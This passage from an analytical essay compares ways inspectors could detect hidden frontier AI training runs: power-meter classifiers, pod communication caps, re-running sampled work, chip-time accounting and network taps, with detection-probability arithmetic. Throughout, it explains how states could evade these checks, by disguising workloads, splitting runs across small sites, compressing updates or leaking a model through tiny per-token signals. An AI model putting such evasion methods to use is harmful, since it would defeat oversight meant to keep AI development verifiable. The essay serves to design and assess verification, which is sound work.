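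The regulator then adds up the operations in each customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged enough data. It compares the total with the legal limit. Switching between providers doesn't help the customer, because the total stays the same. The regulator also checks the jobs' combined speed against a threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model.

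They argue that masking can't defeat the sorting step, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. This is convincing for the total number of operations, but legitimate work needs many operations too. By the estimate in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a thousand H100 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP, the suggested sorting threshold, in about twelve days. A large inference service would therefore soon count as possible training.

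Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training and a regulator could investigate each one. But someone still has to work out what the flagged chips are doing, so using this method to detect divided runs still depends on recognising training, a problem that is only partly solved.

The method also has trouble detecting training that needs little communication. Ordinary training across many machines exchanges data roughly the size of the model after every step. By the time Seferis and Fist wrote, that traffic had been cut about 500-fold, though only for models with up to a billion parameters and with four servers of eight chips each. They expected the remaining traffic to be detectable at frontier scale because it would still be large and would recur at regular intervals. They conceded that their method would fail if developers could train the parts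 of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, but nobody had shown that this worked for frontier models.

Seferis and Fist worked through hypothetical scenarios and argued that their rules would cover them, but they didn't run the method on real cloud records. They also wrote about customers rather than governments. A government could set up front companies and issue them genuine identity papers, which would weaken a method that adds up jobs by customer. If the government owns the data centres, there is no independent provider to file reports.

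A state would more likely spread the work over its own sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several installations of about 5,000 chips might together do a large training run, and that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. Monitoring all these sites would be expensive, but exempting them would let a state split a run among them. Limits on how much data may pass between groups of chips could reduce this problem, as long as training still needs fast connections.

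Whether a slow training run is harmless also depends on whether other developers keep advancing. Seferis and Fist consider a developer who needs three years or more to finish a run "effectively safe", because the rest of the industry will have moved ahead by then. That makes sense for a domestic reporting rule. But under an agreement that stops frontier training everywhere, a state that finishes a secret run after three years may be the only one to have advanced.

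### Falling compute needs

Every estimate so far uses a fixed size for the prohibited run, although better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Seferis and Fist cite research that put this improvement at about threefold a year, and they recommend that experts revise the thresholds regularly.

At that rate, progress would soon make up for the slowdown that disguise causes. The largest slowdown measured on the H200 makes a run take about 3.3 times as long. If a state waited roughly thirteen months for better methods, it could complete a disguised run in the time an undisguised one would have taken at the start. This assumes that research continues at its usual pace. An agreement that restricted research as well as large training runs might slow it, but much of that research uses small experiments that are even harder to detect than training runs.

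Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. They include some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Claude's training took, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research.

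The former American reporting rule used the 10^26 threshold, as does California's SB 53. McCandlish said that a rule based on it alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. He said it might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, not only the size of one training run.

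The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the old American threshold, so Anthropic's figures don't show that anyone can build a frontier model within it. But if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and models that already need less would reach the limit sooner.

The news prompted an argument about whether agreements based on monitoring computing can still work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for most such proposals. Plan A, one such proposal, would publish advances in training methods, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training needs less computing than Plan A's designers thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another participant concluded that covert projects would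 be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic had described most of its models, and its strongest ones may have used more computing. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26. His numbers are an outsider's estimates, but he is right to distinguish dangerous models from good ones. A threshold fails when dangerous models fit under it, which may happen after the first good model does.

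Lowering the threshold in step with progress brings more honest work under inspection and makes smaller data centres worth monitoring. It also weakens the argument from duration, because a run that needs a tenth of the computing takes a tenth of the time on the same chips. With a thorough check on one day in a hundred, a 10-day run would have less than a 10% chance of being checked, compared with 63% for a 100-day run.

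Some researchers would rather limit what models can do than the computing used to train them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and go beyond each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he noted that loss measures only the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would adjust automatically as training became more efficient, which a limit on FLOP can't do. But someone has to run the model to measure its loss, and a state that trains one in secret won't hand it over, so inspectors would still have to find the training run first.

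## Which ways of checking AI computing leave the least room for disguise?

Most of the monitors tested so far look for a hidden training run by judging whether a chip's activity seems normal. Inspectors could instead make the operator declare what every chip is doing and then check the declarations. Or they could arrange the chips so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting.

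Better analysis of power readings may not improve detection much, which is one reason to try other methods. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed for a building's power meter came within 0.04 of the theoretical maximum for any test at detecting undisguised training in the same simulated data. It also detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

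The table compares five designs. Scher and Thiergart made the first three readiness estimates in November 2024. No government appears to have put any of the five into use.

| Design | What inspectors need | Evidence so far | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power baseline recorded during code review | a look at the code for each approved kind of work, then a meter | experiments on single chips | under two years |
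| Limits on communication between groups of chips | special network equipment, cameras and visits, but no code | calculation and simulation | under two years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | code, weights and data, inside a data centre that both sides trust | experiments on whether results repeat exactly | one to five years |
| Accounting for all chip time | a complete register of work, and ways to check it | energy measurements on single chips | no estimate |
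| Network taps | control of every cable that leaves the cluster | software simulation | a few months' engineering for a demonstration |

### Recording a baseline while someone reads the code

An ordinary classifier has to accept every kind of inference, perhaps on software and chips that its designers never saw, so an evader has many kinds of workload to imitate. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An evader who halved the pace of training to match inference would need twice as long, which a state might accept.

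One proposal is to check only whether the chips have departed from an approved workload, such as one version of a Llama model running on 128 H100 chips. An inspector first reads the code while the chips run that workload, and records their power draw and network traffic to train a classifier. After that, the inspector sees only the readings, and asks to see the code again if the readings drift from the baseline or the operator introduces a new kind of work. Reviewing the code also makes it much harder for an operator to hide a training run in the recordings the classifier learns from.

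The single-chip monitor that learned only from declared work is good evidence that a narrow baseline can work for a short list of workloads. So far, only design arguments support the claim that a baseline would hold up against a state.

The main drawback is that inspectors see some of a country's most sensitive code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site and have restricted contact with home. The operator can keep its data private by demonstrating a model on harmless questions, since answering questions about sport should draw much the same power as answering questions about cybersecurity. But every substantial change to the models or software needs another review, so a company that changes its software every few weeks could have inspectors on site almost permanently. Nobody knows how finely to divide the work into baselines, either. The same model might need one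 baseline for 128 chips and another for 16.

### Limiting communication between groups of chips

When many chips train a model together, each group of chips works on different data, and the groups then combine their gradients, which are the proposed changes to the weights. Every weight has its own gradient, so the groups have to send each other a lot. A group that only answers questions has to send and receive far less, because it handles only text.

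Scher and Thiergart compared how much communication training and inference need for Llama 3.1 405B, using groups of 128 H100s that they call pods. At two bytes for each of the model's 405 billion weights, the gradients come to about 810 gigabytes. During training, each pod has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod doing inference reads at most about 40,000 tokens a second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference.

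The proposal would let chips communicate at full speed within a pod, around 400 gigabits a second, but limit traffic with the outside to about 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Inspectors would check the network equipment with cameras and visits, without seeing any code.

A limit on a pod's connection speed should be harder to fool than a power or utilisation monitor because it doesn't depend on a reading that the operator could imitate. Two different computations can draw the same power, but a pod behind a slow connection can't take part in a large training run, whatever software the operator writes. Slowing the training down doesn't help the evader, since slow training is what the inspectors want. This argument is based on the design and supported by arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tested a restricted pod against an adversary.

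An evader could look for another connection, such as a hidden radio link. One with the speed of a 5G phone might be enough, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Pods could also split the model, each holding some of its layers and passing intermediate results to the next. That takes less communication than exchanging gradients, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a link of 1 megabit a second would carry only 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

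The limit doesn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 128 would take about three months, though they would need about 25 years to reach 10^26. Pods of 128 chips would therefore be too large to enforce the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Pods of 16 would be small enough but would run large models less efficiently.

### Distributed training and large files

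Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart allowed for this by assuming that groups of chips could exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress each one a hundredfold. Training would still need 13.1 megabytes a second, about 105 times the proposed limit, so the limit would make it about 105 times slower.

Part of that assumption has since come true. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet involved compressing its updates 146-fold, with negligible loss of quality. With that figure, the slowdown falls from 105-fold to about 72-fold. Further savings would reduce the slowdown in proportion, and inspectors can't lower the limit much without hindering honest inference.

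Separate limits on incoming and outgoing traffic would regain some of the margin. A pod that is generating text sends only about 17 kilobytes a second, whereas a pod in a training run has to send roughly as much as it receives. An outgoing limit close to 17 kilobytes a second would slow training around 500-fold.

Rahman also simulated how bandwidth affects the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, spread over sites that each have no more computing power than 16 H100s. The hardware would cost about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The simulation extrapolates a long way from small experiments, but the steep rise between 30 and 10 megabits suggests that a limit of 1 megabit a second would be a serious obstacle.

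Rahman nevertheless rates bandwidth caps as ineffective against states. That judgement concerns chips that inspectors haven't found, on ordinary internet connections that an evader can upgrade. It doesn't apply to a pod whose cables the inspectors control.

A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would hamper some legitimate work. A one-megabyte image would occupy a pod's whole connection for eight seconds, and video would be worse. Even text can be a problem. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), services that stream replies add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token. A busy pod would exceed the limit more than tenfold unless the operator added the formatting outside the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and watching the rest more closely, or letting models receive images but reply only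 in text.

Loading the Llama model into a pod through the restricted connection would take about 75 days. The equipment would therefore need a switch that allows full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to check what passes through at those times. Pods that exchanged updates only then would take about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no higher than 500 steps.

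Changes in how developers train models may weaken this design more than faster connections would. If most of the computing goes into generating text for a model to learn from, a pod can do that work with little communication. Rahman adds that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are easier to spread over many sites than the first stage of training. A communication limit therefore works best against the first stage, but developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages.

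### Re-running samples of declared work

Under this design, the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do. For a training run, the register contains the code, the data, the random seed and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors pick a short segment, rerun it from one saved copy in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next copy. They can check inference in the same way, by running the recorded questions through the declared model and comparing the answers. The trusted data centre has to release only whether the results matched.

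Imitation is much harder here because the declared computation has a particular result. An evader can make training draw as much power as inference, but must also produce the answers the declared model would have given.

Rerunning a computation doesn't always reproduce the original output exactly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a small change can alter the next word that a model writes. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and an evader can exploit that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues cite experiments in which inference gave identical results when repeated on the same hardware with the same software settings. They also report that DeepSeek has released software that makes results independent of how a server groups its requests, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact repetition looks achievable,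 but nobody has tried the complete procedure against a hostile operator.

The harder requirement may be the trusted data centre, because neither the United States nor China would readily trust AI chips supplied by the other. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a simple checking device that gives an ordinary AI chip the inputs but withholds the answer the operator declared. Even a sabotaged chip can't fake a match with an answer it has never received, so the inspectors need to trust only the simple device. The operator, the inspectors and a third party would each bring their own equipment, and no verdict would leave the room unless all three agreed. The system is unfinished, and the paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes.

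An operator might also declare results that it did not compute in the way it described, which would free chips for something else. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests to catch this, and list those tests among the unsolved research problems. Re-running can check only the work in the register, so if the operator leaves out a training run, no sample will include it.

### Accounting for all chip time

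Inspectors can deal with omissions by showing that the declared work leaves too little chip time for a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 1,000 of these chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a month, so inspectors could rule out a complete violation within that month by verifying more than 61% of them. Over a year, they would need to verify about 97%, because unexplained hours from different months could belong to the same run.

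The verified hours can come from several sources, including re-run samples, pods with communication limits and chips that are switched off. Communication limits are convenient because inspectors don't have to know how efficiently a pod worked, whereas efficiency matters a great deal when they check declared work. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so an honest operator does more arithmetic than the finished model required. An evader could claim more repetition than actually took place and use the time for something else.

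Baker and colleagues suggest using external sensors to look for declared work that runs more slowly than it should, or chips that draw more power than the work needs. Inspectors would have to know how fast a competent operator would do the same job, and they may mistake an operator with bad software for a cheat.

Energy measurements alone aren't precise enough. Even the tightest bound from the A100 study left room for hidden computing equal to 5.9% of capacity, and inspectors in this example can tolerate only about 3%.

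### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The operator keeps the data and inspectors receive only the hashes, so the data stays secret.

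Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes. The operator has to produce the data behind them in a secure room, where machines check that the data matches the hashes and re-run the work that supposedly generated it. The operator can't rewrite the record because the inspectors already hold the hashes. The operator can check that the tap isn't leaking secrets, because a piece of glass splits the outgoing light and gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

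An evader that knows a power monitor's classifier can design its workload to pass, but a tap forces it to commit to a record before it knows which parts inspectors will examine or what software they will use. Cankaya notes that inspectors could return to old records with better tools. A state could still rehearse against a replica of the whole system, but not against software written later.

The tap is meant to keep the results of hidden training from leaving the cluster, but it doesn't prevent the training itself. A secretly trained model serves little purpose unless someone can take it out of the cluster or use its answers. Those answers would also have to cross the tap, where a re-run of the approved model should fail to reproduce them.

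How well re-running works as a check depends on how exactly the computation can be repeated. If the check has to tolerate small differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token a model outputs. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures, by contrast, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

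Nobody has yet built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built equipment that performs some of the device's functions at that speed, and stock exchanges and armed forces already use network taps. The design also works only if the operator has no other way to get information out, so inspectors would have to guard against signals sent by radio or along power lines.

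In theory, combining taps with re-running leaves an evader the least room for disguise, because it ties what leaves the cluster to specific computations that inspectors can repeat. It also depends on more untested equipment than the other methods. Communication limits are simpler and probably closer to being ready for use, but an evader could still train within a pod.

### How much random sampling can catch

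Inspectors don't have to re-run everything. Suppose they check a share s of all units of work, chosen at random, and k of the units are prohibited. If every check is reliable and the choices are independent, the chance of catching at least one prohibited unit is

1 − (1 − s)^k

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 2,190 pod-hours, where a pod-hour is one hour of work by 128 H100s. Inspectors who check one pod-hour in a thousand have an 89% chance of catching the run, and checking one in 500 raises the chance to almost 99%. In a data centre with 16,000 chips, re-running one pod-hour in 500 would take only about 32 similar chips.

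Spreading the training thinly among honest work doesn't necessarily help the evader, because more pod-hours then contain some of it, but making the run smaller does. If better methods cut the computing needed by 90%, k falls to 219, and checking one pod-hour in 500 would catch the run only about 35% of the time. Inspectors would have to check one in 50 to restore the original odds.

The formula also assumes that the prohibited work is in the register or the tap's records, since inspectors can't draw a unit that isn't listed. The operator must also commit to the record before learning which units are selected. The randomised malware detectors relied on a similar secret, but their evaders could still adjust later behaviour after seeing a verdict. The operator can't change the work being checked, because it is already done.

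The strongest assumption is that the check always recognises prohibited work. If it does so with probability d, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of catching the run becomes 1 − (1 − sd)^k. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier detected one unfamiliar white-box disguise 43% of the time. At that rate, checking one pod-hour in 500 would still catch the run 85% of the time. Before retraining, the classifier detected one white-box disguise only 6% of the time, which would lower the chance to 23%. If a disguise fools the check every time, d is zero and more sampling doesn't help. Sampling therefore suits re-running, which tests a specific claim, better than it suits a classifier that one disguise may defeat repeatedly.

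Cankaya argues that a state wanting to keep its violation secret is easier to deter than an open attacker, because it has to avoid detection every time. Deterrence depends on how inspectors respond to a mismatch, which could come from cheating but also from a software bug or a cosmic ray changing a bit in memory. In the example with 16,000 chips, inspectors would make six checks a day. If one honest check in a thousand failed, they would see about two false alarms a year, few enough to investigate. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must reveal at each stage of an investigation. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a real malfunction could lead to an accusation against an honest government.

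### When extra layers help

If two monitors each miss 30% of disguised runs and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of those runs get past both. If the same disguises defeat both monitors, 30% still get past, and the second monitor adds only false alarms.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their results as a lower bound on what a layered monitor could achieve, which is reasonable if the layers have different weaknesses. But even quite different instruments can share a weakness. Their telemetry and the current probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* were both vulnerable to much the same disguise.

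A power meter and a communication limit should make a better pair. The strategy that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' tracker varied the amount of work in each training step, which changes the rhythm of the power draw but doesn't remove the need to exchange updates between pods. Re-running adds a different obstacle, because smoothing the power trace or slowing the exchange of updates won't produce the declared results. No one has tested such a combination, so the case for it rests on how the parts work.

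Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance alone. One uses security features in the chips. Two use external devices, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The external devices may be less independent than they look, because the same guards, cameras and seals would protect all of them. A state that got past the guards might be able to tamper with both the taps and the sensors.

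Whistleblowers and interviews don't depend on chip signals, so no disguised workload can defeat them. The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how their value grows with the size of a project. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and telling few of them what they are working on. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though they consider the programmes simple and ready to use.

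Rahman is more pessimistic about governments, and rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against other evaders but not against them, since a programme in one country can't easily reach people working for another. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Rahman also notes that technical limits can make whistleblowing more effective. For example, if a rule forces an evader to spread its chips over hundreds of small sites, the evader must hire more people to install and maintain them, who could report it.

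Rahman gives short-notice inspections a medium rating against states. Such inspections have a strong precedent. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities for years under a treaty that allowed up to 18 visits a year. Finding one site of a scattered training run may yield evidence that exposes the others. But with some newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.
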